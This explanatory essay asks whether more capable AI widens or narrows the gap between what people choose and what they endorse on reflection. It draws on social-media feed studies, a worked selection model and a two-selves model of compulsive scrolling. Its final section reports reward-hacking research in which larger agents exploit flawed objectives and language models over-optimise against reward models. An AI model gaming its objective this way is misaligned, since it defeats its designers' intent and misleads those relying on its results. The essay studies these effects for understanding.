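# Does more capable AI widen or narrow the gap between what people choose and what they endorse on reflection?

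## What people choose, what they endorse on reflection, and what capability means

Suppose a person plans to be asleep by eleven but opens a short-video app in bed at half past ten and watches until one in the morning. They freely chose every video, and the app logged two and a half hours of steady watching. Yet the next day they would sincerely say that two of those hours were a mistake.

Recommender systems, the software that picks and orders what people see on services such as TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), learn mostly from logs of this kind. An evening that the viewer regrets therefore enters the training data as a success. Some people expect that as the AI behind these services improves, it will find ever more tempting material, and viewers will regret more of the hours they spend. Others expect that systems that understand language will let people say what they want and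 get it.

### Three kinds of preference

A *revealed preference* is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, based on things like what they click, how long they watch, what they buy and whether they come back. Companies record much of this behaviour as *engagement*, the measured use of a service. A *reflective preference* is what the person would endorse after informed and unhurried thought. Nobody can observe that directly, and the closest available approximation is usually a *stated preference*, which is what the person says they want in a survey, a settings menu or a message to a chatbot.

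What people say they want is evidence of their reflective preferences, but sometimes poor evidence. People answer carelessly, flatter themselves, or state preferences they don't hold to later. Our late-night viewer keeps watching videos but says they want to go to sleep at eleven. Their reflective preference is probably close to what they say, but it could differ. After thinking it over, they might decide that half an hour of videos after a hard day is worth a little lost sleep. The *revealed–reflective gap* is the difference between what behaviour-based optimisation gives people and what they would endorse on reflection.

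The distinction is much older than feeds. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on observed choices alone, with no assumptions about what goes on in the buyer's head, an approach he later named "revealed preference". The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1970s that behaviour shows only a person's manifest preferences. He defined their true preferences as those they would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people also have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but doesn't want to be moved by that desire. Harsanyi's account covers people who choose badly because they lack information, but Frankfurt's addict may be fully informed, as may the viewer who is awake at one in the morning.

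Platforms have mostly followed Samuelson in inferring what people want from what they choose. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) notes that nearly all models of users assume this link between behaviour and wants. Economists have good reason to rely on behaviour, because what people say can fail to predict what they do, and people can tell questioners what they seem to want to hear.

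### How a feed ranks its items

Most large recommenders score each candidate item and show the highest scorers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, give the general form of the score for a user *u* and an item *i*:

score(u, i) = w₁f₁(u, i) + w₂f₂(u, i) + … + wₙfₙ(u, i)

or, in short, the sum of wₖfₖ. Each fₖ is a prediction, typically the probability that this user will take some action on this item, such as liking it or commenting on it. A few of the predictions have nothing to do with the user, for example the likelihood that the item breaks the service's content rules. Each wₖ is a weight, a number that sets how much the prediction counts.

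In 2023, Twitter published the weights its feed algorithm gave to different kinds of predicted engagement, which no major platform had done before, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* (Knight First Amendment Institute). The algorithm weighted predicted replies up to 27 times as heavily as predicted likes, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), while the figures in NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* imply a ratio of 54 to 1.

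Even the lower ratio, which gives likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 27, can put a post above one the user is four times as likely to like. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. Post A then scores 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47. If post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, it scores 0.05 + 0.81 = 0.86 and appears first.

Machine learning models make the predictions from records of past behaviour. The company picks the weights, usually with the help of A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a service and compare the results. More capable AI makes the predictions more accurate, but it does not by itself change the weights.

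A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. A person can make a request that no button covers, such as "something calm, and nothing after eleven", and the model can act on it. The scoring formula above can't use that request unless someone adds a term for it. Companies already collect some statements of what people want through surveys about single posts and controls such as "show less", though these convey less detail than a sentence can. Narayanan noted that Twitter's formula put a high weight on predicted negative feedback.

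A ranking system can use the same type of neural network as a language model, though, so the network type doesn't explain the difference. X released a new version of its ranking code in January 2026, and the system runs on a transformer (the network design behind today's language models) ported from the language model Grok-1, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The system still predicts engagement, and X describes the final score as a weighted combination of those predictions. Language-model technology has improved the predictions, but they are still added up in the same way.

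### What capability consists of

"More capable" covers several abilities, which can have opposite effects on the gap. One is *search strength*. An *optimiser* here means any system that selects or generates options to score highly on some objective, and its search strength is how many options it can consider or create and how well it predicts their scores. If the objective is watch time, an optimiser with greater search strength is better at finding videos that a particular viewer will keep watching.

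*Comprehension* is how accurately a system works out from language what a person wants, including what they leave unstated. A system with good comprehension would infer that the viewer who types "help me relax before bed" almost certainly does not mean three hours of relaxing videos.

A model that writes, speaks and makes video can produce content to order, as well as choose from what people have already uploaded. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform choosing from a vast number of posts to a party host who could bioengineer potato chips to maximise how many the guests eat. The comparison applies more literally to a generative model, since it can make items that don't yet exist. It could equally produce a ten-minute wind-down programme that no creator had thought worth making.

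Another ability is modeling a particular user, which means predicting what this person will do at this hour and in this mood. A cruder system would go by what similar people did. Suppose a system learns that one viewer's resolve gives way at about a quarter to eleven. It could use that fact equally well to time an irresistible video or a reminder to stop. A single model can have all these abilities at once, but having them does not determine what it will do with them.

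### Two measurements of the gap

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured how far people's phone use exceeds what they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 the economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an Android app that logged their screen time. They tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and randomised two treatments independently.

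One treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override them immediately. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78% set limits tight enough to bind and kept them into the final weeks. Use in the treatment group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks' access to the feature. It is hard to infer preferences directly from this behaviour, because people chose both to scroll and to restrict their scrolling.

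For three weeks, the other treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. The economists interpret this as habit formation, meaning that use today raises the demand for use tomorrow.

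Their best-known number, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, comes from combining the two results in a model. Lapses of self-control add about 22 minutes to a day's use. Those minutes strengthen the habit, which raises the next day's use, and the extra accumulates until it levels off at 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The measured effect is 16%, and the rest is inference that depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade. Some of the choices behind the estimate are cautious, such as the assumption that the limits removed the whole self-control problem. Others may inflate it. The surveys guided participants through setting limits to match their own ideal, and the economists suspect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

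The effect also varies widely between people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) revisit the experiment in a policy brief, *Digital addiction*, and estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. About a third reported often telling themselves "just a few more minutes", and both treatments reduced reports of losing sleep. Someone who overuses an app in this sense can still benefit from it a good deal and may be glad it exists. The brief puts the yearly loss from self-control problems in the United States at roughly $20 billion, while estimates of the yearly consumer benefit from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. TikTok was not among the apps in the study, and short video has grown a great deal since 2020, so the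 figures may be out of date for the case that opened this section.

Time spent is weak evidence of whether people would rather have seen something else. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users about this directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets from each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the tweets together and asked about each one whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it. The chronological set is a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow with some deliberation. If the ranked tweets are angrier than the chronological ones, the user's choice of accounts can't fully explain the difference.

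Across all tweets, users rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings), but they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political picks also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the service. So what users did roughly matched what they said they wanted over the feed as a whole, but not for political tweets.

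A quick answer about the fifteenth tweet in a row is more deliberate than a click, but it is still far from informed, unhurried thought. In the same study, when Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, largely because tweets from the other political side dropped out. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. On reflection, some users might endorse that feed while others might be embarrassed by it, which is a reason to distinguish what users say they want from what they endorse on reflection.

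Epstein and colleagues have since audited X with 715 American users, in the autumn of 2024, comparing the values users said they held with those expressed in posts. The values in posts from followed accounts tended to match the users' own, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking amplified correlated negatively with the users' own, at −0.15. A replication again found misalignment for Democrats, but a very slight positive match for Republicans.

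The proposed explanation involves the formula's weights. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their stated values fairly well, but the posts they replied to fitted barely or not at all, plausibly because people reply to posts that annoy them. The formula counts each reply many times over. The evidence for this explanation is thin. It consists of 961 engagement events from 149 people, only a small fraction of them replies, and the causal claim was not tested. If the explanation is right, part of the gap comes from which behaviour the company decided to count, so weakness of will cannot account for all of it.

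### The case for widening and the case for narrowing

In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls social media feeds an example of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from what people want. He writes that the algorithms are "incredible at getting you to keep scrolling" and capture people's short-term preferences, but do so by exploiting something in the brain that overrides long-term ones. He offers no data for this, but the concession is striking from someone who sells AI, because by his account the feeds do harm by being good at their task.

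The argument that more capable AI widens the gap starts from the fact that behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people would endorse. Among millions of possible items, some will score very well on behaviour because they prompt choices people wouldn't endorse. A weak optimiser seldom finds these items, while a strong one finds them, creates them when they don't exist, and times them to the person. Kleinberg and colleagues add that this doesn't require greed. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful one, and a platform that sincerely wants users to be happy but judges happiness by the length of their visits can make them worse off, like a host who keeps refilling the chips because the guests keep eating. They note that the outcome depends on the content, since refilling the salad would do no harm.

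The argument that more capable AI narrows the gap starts with why feeds rely on behaviour. Feeds collect billions of clicks but few survey answers or presses of "show less", and Milli and colleagues list this scarcity among the reasons engagement still dominates ranking. The viewer who wanted a calm half hour and then bed had no way to tell the app. A language model can judge every candidate video against that request, and researchers have begun to try this in feeds steered by written requests. As models get better at understanding people, they can also infer what someone left unsaid and ask when a request is unclear. If the gap comes mainly from the system's ignorance of what people want, a more capable system will narrow it.

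Each argument depends on a premise that has nothing to do with capability. For widening, the premise is that the objective stays fixed on behaviour while search improves. For narrowing, it is that somebody gives the viewer's request some *weight on stated goals*, meaning how much the system's objective counts stated preferences relative to predicted behaviour. With that weight at zero, a system could understand the request perfectly and still queue the next video at eleven. Carroll and colleagues expect the platform, or possibly the user, to set the weight. Milli and colleagues point out that a company funded by advertising has reason to keep it low if a higher weight would reduce time on the service, although some companies report that using survey answers in their ranking made people more likely to come back.

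## What widening and narrowing would mean, in a worked model

People who disagree about whether better AI widens the gap may be talking about different things. Suppose the app used by the viewer who meant to be asleep by eleven gets much more capable AI over the next year.

"Widening" could mean three things. First, *delivered* reflective value could fall, so that the viewer would endorse next year's videos less than this year's. Second, the *shortfall* could grow, which is the reflective value of the best available option minus that of the option delivered. This can happen even while the viewer's evenings improve, if the best possible evening improves faster than the actual one. Third, the viewer could change, so that after a year on the app, what draws them in and what they endorse have less in common.

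If delivered value falls, the viewer would have been better off with a weaker AI. A growing shortfall only means that the app fell further short of the value it could have delivered. If the viewer's own preferences have diverged from each other, switching to a better app may not help much.

A small model shows how these readings can conflict. It is hypothetical, and nobody has fitted it to a real feed, so the signs of its results matter more than their sizes.

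### The set-up

Each option has a reflective value *v*, which follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option with *v* = 0 is therefore average, and one with a negative *v* is worse than average. Each option also has a temptation *t*, which measures how much it attracts the person for reasons other than its reflective value, such as a cliffhanger or an insult aimed at someone they dislike. The system scores *N* options and delivers the one with the highest score. A larger *N* represents greater search strength.

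Let m_N denote the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.54 for ten draws, the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24 for a thousand, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 6.45 for ten billion. Going from ten options to a thousand therefore roughly doubles m_N, and doubling it again takes about ten million times as many options.

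The top score *S* lies, on average, m_N × sd(S) above the mean, where sd is the standard deviation. When *v* and *S* are jointly normal, options with a score of *s* have an average reflective value of s × cov(v, S) / var(S). Here var is the variance (the standard deviation squared) and cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. Putting the top score in place of *s* gives:

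expected delivered value = m_N × cov(v, S) / sd(S)

Because *v* has a standard deviation of 1, the fraction is just the correlation between the score and reflective value. Call it *r*. The best available option has an expected value of m_N, so:

delivered value = r × m_N

shortfall = (1 − r) × m_N

Considering more options raises m_N and leaves *r* alone.

### Case A: temptation unrelated to value

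Let the score be S = v + t, where *t* is independent of *v* and also has a standard deviation of 1. Then cov(v, S) = 1 and var(S) = 1 + 1 = 2, so *r* = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The delivered value is 1.54 × 0.71 = 1.09 with ten options and 2.29 with a thousand. The viewer gains a lot from the stronger search, even though temptation accounts for half of the variance in the score.

The shortfall grows too, from 0.45 to 0.95, so the claims that AI has improved this feed and that it has widened the gap could both be true. As a share of the best available option, the gap stays the same, because the delivered option is worth 71% of the best one at either size of search.

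A wide search also makes the system very unlikely to deliver the single best option. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes that even when two measures have a correlation of 0.95, the top option out of a million on one measure will almost never be the top option on the other. It warns against reading much into this, because the average value of the pick keeps rising as the search widens. A better video somewhere among the thousand doesn't show that the ranking hurt the viewer.

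### Case B: temptation at the expense of value

Now give temptation a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with reflective value. The covariance of *v* and *t* is −0.75 × 1 × 2 = −1.5, and so:

cov(v, S) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5

var(S) = 1 + 4 + 2 × (−1.5) = 2

r = −0.5 / √2 = −0.35

The delivered value is −0.54 with ten options and −1.15 with a thousand. The viewer would do better with a random pick, and stronger search lowers the value further. This happens even though the score counts reflective value at full weight, because the most tempting options tend to be bad and temptation varies more than value does.

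*r* is negative only if temptation is negatively correlated with value and varies more than value does. If σ is the standard deviation of temptation and ρ its correlation with value, ρσ must be below −1. With σ = 2, that means a correlation below −0.5. If temptation varies no more than value does, σ is at most 1, so no correlation can make *r* negative.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a model close to this one, in which the goal and the discrepancy between goal and metric are normally distributed and may be correlated. They find a benign form of the law, in which pushing the metric up keeps pushing the goal up, even though the two become nearly uncorrelated among the top scorers. However, this result assumes that the goal varies more than the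 discrepancy, which somebody would have to check on a real feed. Case B breaks that assumption. With its numbers, their formula gives a slope of −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers reflective value by a quarter of a point.

Predicting scores more accurately has much the same effect as adding options. *Ranking by engagement* (2023), a practitioner's note that also models ranking with normal distributions, observes that a better classifier makes more spread-out predictions, which widens the range of outcomes a platform can reach. Suppose the system's estimate of *S* has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and an upgrade removes that error. With a thousand options, the delivered value rises from 1.87 to 2.29 in case A and falls from −0.94 to −1.15 in case B.

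### Case C: adding what the person asks for

Keep the hostile conditions of case B, but let the person say what they want. The system reads the request and estimates each option's reflective value as *v* plus an error *e*, independent of everything else, with a standard deviation of 1. The error covers the system's misunderstandings and also the person's poor descriptions of their own wishes. The score becomes:

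S = v + t + w × (v + e)

The weight on stated goals is *w*, usually the company's choice, and it plays the same part as the control weight in CTRL-Rec, the method of Carroll and colleagues. With w = 1, the score is 2v + t + e, and so:

cov(v, S) = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5

var(S) = 4 + 4 + 1 + 2 × 2 × (−1.5) = 3

r = 0.5 / √3 = 0.29

The delivered value is now +0.44 with ten options and +0.94 with a thousand. Stronger search now helps the viewer instead of harming them, even though the available options are the same as before.

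| Case | Delivered value, N = 10 | Delivered value, N = 1,000 | Shortfall, N = 10 | Shortfall, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: temptation unrelated to value | 1.09 | 2.29 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| B: temptation at the expense of value | −0.54 | −1.15 | 2.08 | 4.39 |
| C: case B plus a request, w = 1 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 2.31 |

The shortfall grows with search in every row, as it must, because it equals (1 − r) × m_N, and *r* is below 1 unless the score tracks reflective value perfectly. Defining "the gap" as the shortfall therefore nearly guarantees that it widens, at least when only search improves.

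Improvements in comprehension can shrink the shortfall because they change *r*, provided the weight is high enough. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the error, so that better comprehension means a smaller *s*. Then:

r = (w − 0.5) / √(2 − w + (1 + s²) × w²)

With a thousand options, this formula gives the following delivered values:

| Weight on stated goals (w) | Error of standard deviation 1 | No error |
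|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| 0.25 | −0.59 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 2.43 |

At a weight of w = 0, comprehension drops out of the formula, so it has no effect. At 0.25, better comprehension makes things very slightly worse. The request is too weak to reverse the score's direction, so removing the error only makes the system pick more consistently by a score that still points the wrong way. Above 0.5, comprehension helps, and the benefit grows with the weight. Perfect comprehension adds 0.21 at a weight of 1 and 0.71 at a weight of 2.

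A combined upgrade can more than offset the increase in the shortfall caused by searching more options. With ten options, a weight of 1 and the original error, the shortfall is 1.09. With a thousand options, a weight of 2 and no error, it falls to 0.81. If the weight stayed at 1, the same improvements in search and comprehension would raise the shortfall to 2.10.

More weight on requests isn't always better, though. In case A, where behaviour is informative, the best weight is exactly 1 if the person's request has an error with a standard deviation of 1. With a thousand options, that weight gives a delivered value of 2.65, compared with 2.29 from using only behaviour or only the request.

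### Which case a real feed resembles

The sign of *r* probably differs between kinds of content, and it certainly depends on the proxy used for reflective value. According to *Ranking by engagement*, content with higher predicted engagement tends to bring higher long-run retention and favourable answers to questions such as "do you want to see more of this?", but it tends to be of lower quality by more objective tests, such as whether a headline misleads. A feed could therefore look like case A if users' ratings count as reflective value and like case B if accuracy does. *Ranking by engagement* also says that people often rate misinformation as informative, which suggests that many would revise their ratings if they knew more. These are one practitioner's judgements, drawn partly from leaked documents, and they are better evidence for the signs of the correlations than for their sizes.

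The Twitter ratings that Milli and colleagues collected were mixed. The algorithm scored slightly higher than a chronological feed overall, but not on politics.

Measuring the correlation on a live feed is hard because the feed shows only items that have already scored well. Suppose case A holds, so temptation and value are unrelated across all the options. Among options with a score of 4, one with a value of 3 must have a temptation of 1, and one with a value of 1 must have a temptation of 3. The more tempting items people see therefore have lower value, and an analyst could easily mistake case A for case B. *Ranking by engagement* raises a similar problem about a leaked Facebook analysis, in which low-quality posts had higher predicted engagement. If the ranking already penalised low quality, dull low-quality posts would never have appeared, and that alone could produce the pattern.

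We can't tell from session length either whether the gap has widened or narrowed. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the thoughtful self gains from items until it has had enough, after which the impulsive self may keep the session going when the time would be better spent elsewhere. Suppose the time each item takes would be worth 1 if spent elsewhere, and each item is worth 1.2 to the thoughtful self, which stays interested for ten items on average. The average session then has a net value of 2. Now the platform changes its content, and its logs show that the average session has grown to 11 items. The net value rises to 2.2 if the thoughtful self is staying interested for one more item, but falls to 1 if the impulsive self is adding an item that the thoughtful self gets nothing from.

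### What the model leaves out

The results above rely on normal distributions rarely producing extreme values. Heavy-tailed distributions produce them much more often. If temptation has heavy tails and reflective value doesn't, an extremely high score almost always comes from extreme temptation. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a score that adds an independent error to true value. They prove that if the error's tail is heavy enough, the expected true value of options scoring above a threshold falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the tails are light enough and true value has no upper limit, that expected value grows without bound. In a heavy-tailed version of case A, the viewer could therefore benefit at first, then lose the gains and end up no better off than with a random pick.

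*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) offers a rough rule for how narrowly to select. If the discrepancy between measure and goal is heavy-tailed, selecting too small a fraction of top scorers can be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, it would be unwise to select more narrowly than the top 14%. A feed that shows ten items out of thousands selects far more narrowly than that. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cautions that such results hold for particular families of distributions, though they suggest that the relative thickness of the tails matters most.

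It isn't clear which kind of tail real feeds have. When Kwa and colleagues tested two models that score chatbot answers, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, but chatbots are a different product from feeds. Carroll and colleagues found that blending films' raw scores for engagement and for the user's request worked worse than blending each film's rank on the two scores. They suspect this was because the two scores had very different tails.

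Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee a good result if the error depends on the value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which only middling options, those within one standard deviation of average, carry any error. The error averages zero at every level of value, so the score looks unbiased. But only middling options can score above their true value, and with enough of them the top scorer is nearly always a middling option, so searching through more options stops improving the result.

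The relation between temptation and value may also be curved, rather than linear as in the normal model. Kleinberg and colleagues consider content that becomes more enjoyable as it becomes harder to put down. In the ten-item example, one version of their formulas gives the user a net benefit of 2 from sessions of 10 items, 3 from sessions of 11 and 1.2 from sessions of 14. Beyond that, the user eventually quits altogether. A modest improvement in the optimiser therefore helps this user, but a larger one in the same direction hurts them. Neither case A nor case B can reproduce this reversal.

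The model also keeps the person's preferences fixed, so it can't show what they choose moving away from what they endorse. But it can show how much that change would matter if an app caused it. Moving from case A's conditions to case B's, with a thousand options in both, lowers the delivered value from 2.29 to −1.15. Increasing the search from ten options to a thousand never changed the value by that much.

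Finally, the system in the model only chooses among options that chance has supplied, while a generative system can make new ones to fit a target. If it could make the kind of option that a search of ten billion would select, m_N would rise from 3.24 to 6.45, and the delivered value would reach 4.56 in case A or −2.28 in case B. It might also make combinations of value and temptation that no creator has produced before, for which the correlation measured on existing videos would be a poor guide.

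## Stronger search for content that holds attention

Suppose the owner of the viewer's short-video app upgrades everything except its objective, which is still minutes watched. The feed used to rank a few thousand recent clips, and now it ranks every clip on the service. The larger pool contains clips that this viewer would find very hard to close. But the returns from a bigger pool diminish quickly, as they did in the worked selection model.

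A bigger pool of clips helps only if the system can predict which ones will hold a particular person's attention. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) prompts a language model to predict the rating and written review a user would give an item. The prompt instructs the model to look beyond the user's average rating and consider what in the item would resonate with them emotionally.

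Finally, the owner can generate content instead of waiting for creators to upload the right clip. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system that does this for adverts and marketing emails. Its ranking model learns from past experiments that randomly assigned people to different versions of a message. A generative model then rewrites human drafts, guided by the ranking model. An online experiment tests a shortlist on real recipients, and the advertiser sends out the winner. The system maximises the chance that someone opens or clicks, without accounting for whether they were glad they did.

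These upgrades harm viewers only if the clips that hold their attention longest differ from the clips they would endorse. People who expect a difference often cite experiments on birds.

### Superstimuli

A *superstimulus* is an artificial stimulus that triggers a response more strongly than the natural things the response evolved or was learned for. The idea comes from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, who found that some birds would rather sit on giant, brightly coloured plaster eggs than on their own. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In experiments that Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck published in 1950, the chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands near the tip than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. The rod looks very little like a gull, but it exaggerates the few features that trigger pecking.

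Part of this applies to media. If attention depends mostly on a few cues, such as a face in distress or an unfinished story, content can exaggerate those cues and drop everything that used to come with them. Tinbergen had to guess which cues mattered and build his dummies by hand, but a system that tests thousands of variants can find them without anyone knowing what they are.

But a strong response isn't necessarily harmful. A bird that broods a plaster egg may lose its real clutch, while someone gripped by a thriller may endorse all the time they spent on it. People can also notice that an app is keeping them up and delete it, whereas the bird can't decide to return to its own eggs.

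The evidence that generated media work as superstimuli is also much weaker than the evidence from gulls. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) argues that language models have mass appeal because developers train them on human ratings. It cites several studies in which people rated AI-generated content above human work, but concedes that the evidence of commercial success is anecdotal. A high rating shows that people like something, but not that they struggle to stop reading or watching it.

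### Two selves and one app

Kleinberg and colleagues offer a way to separate content that people struggle to put down from content that they value. They model a user as having a thoughtful self and an impulsive self, and a session as a string of items. The thoughtful self gets an average value of *v* from each item while it is still interested. Each item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the thoughtful self remains interested with probability *q*, which they call the content's span.

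The impulsive self reacts faster than the thoughtful self. An item appeals to it with probability *p*, called moreishness, and when that happens the person goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to continue. The thoughtful self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows how the impulsive self behaves. It opens the app only if the whole session, including the part it won't control, is worth having on average.

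A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the thoughtful self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average. The second lasts for as long as each item keeps appealing to the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. During this overrun the person gains nothing and still pays *W* per item. So:

wanted items = 1 / (1 − q)

overrun = p / (1 − p)

session length = wanted items + overrun

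net value = (v − W) × wanted items − W × overrun

If the net value would be negative, the person stays away, and both session length and net value are zero.

The platform can see session length but not net value. For a small change in content, the last formula gives:

change in net value = (v − W) × change in wanted items + wanted items × change in v − W × change in overrun

A rise in either span or moreishness alone makes sessions longer. The person is better off if span rose, as long as each item is worth more than the time it takes, and worse off if moreishness rose. When several things change at once, a longer session lowers welfare if the loss from the extra overrun exceeds the gains from the other two terms.

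Engagement and welfare can also diverge without moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises session length differs from the content that maximises net value, the former must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. Suppose one tutorial takes 20 items worth 1.5 each and another takes 30 items worth 1.2 each, with *W* at 1 and no moreishness in either. The longer tutorial produces more engagement, but its net value is 6, compared with 10 for the shorter one.

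They also prove that maximising session length gives the user nearly the best outcome available if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item.

In a numerical example of the harmful case, each clip lasts a minute, with W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.95. The viewer wants to watch for 20 minutes on average. The platform then makes its clips more moreish and changes nothing else.

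| Moreishness (p) | Overrun, minutes | Session length, minutes | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 24 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 11.5 if opened | 0 | 0 (−1.5 if opened) |

In the platform's logs, every step down to the fourth row looks like an improvement. Then the viewer stops opening the app.

The table also shows why better prediction could be risky. In this model, the viewer gets a chance to leave when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. If one clip in five is unappealing in this way, the average overrun, or time spent watching past the point of interest, is 4 minutes. If a better recommender cuts the share to one in ten, the average rises to 9 minutes, and at one in twenty it rises to 19. Each halving of the share slightly more than doubles the overrun.

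Better prediction would usually find more valuable clips as well, which can outweigh the overrun until moreishness gets too high.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply the same reasoning to menus, such as the thumbnails beside a video. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of catching the impulsive self, the chance that at least one in a menu of five does so is 67%. A longer menu also gives the thoughtful self better options. In their calculations, the menu that maximises engagement is usually longer than the one that maximises welfare, but they construct a case where it is shorter.

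### Do more capable systems exploit flawed objectives more?

The two-selves model shows what happens if a platform moves towards moreish content, but not that a more capable optimiser would move further that way than a weaker one. The experiments that directly vary capability come from fields other than media, and mostly concern *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on its objective by doing something its designers didn't want.

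Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by trial and error in four simulations: road traffic, a response to COVID, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed objectives and varied the agents' size by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. In five of the nine cases, the outcome the designers wanted got worse as the agents got larger. In four of those five, it got worse suddenly when agents above a certain size adopted a different strategy.

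One traffic objective rewarded high average speed, although the designers wanted short journeys. Small agents merged their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger agents learned to hold their own cars on the slip road forever. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but it also raised the average journey time.

In the other four cases, greater capability didn't worsen the true outcome. One objective in the Atari game rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, when the true goal was a high score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more. The kind of flaw in the objective seems to matter. The true outcome fell in one of the four cases where the objective included the right things with the wrong weights, and in three of the four where it used a different quantity as a stand-in.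 Minutes watched is a stand-in for value to the viewer, so a feed looks more like the second group, though eight cases from four simulations are weak evidence.

Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. If this training goes too far, the language model exploits the reward model's errors, and its answers get worse while the predicted score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid the expense of collecting human judgements, they used a large reward model as a substitute. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the large model's score.

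In one of their two methods, the system generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The true score then follows this curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's original ones, while α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, with height α²/4β. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and halving β doubles both the height of the peak and how far the answers can move before further optimisation does harm. More training data for the reward model also helped.

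Gao and colleagues compared two *policies* (the language models being optimised), one with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and one with 6 billion. The larger policy did not over-optimise more. It started out better and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' true scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between predicted and true scores was almost the same. The researchers were surprised by this result. They warn that they tested only two sizes and that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

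The two results conflict less than they appear to. Pan and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes and compared agents after training, while Gao and colleagues compared models that had moved the same distance from their starting points. A larger agent that moves further from its starting point could do more harm even if each step is no worse. The objectives also had different flaws. The speed objective was wrong by design, whereas a reward model is roughly right on familiar answers and goes wrong on unfamiliar ones.

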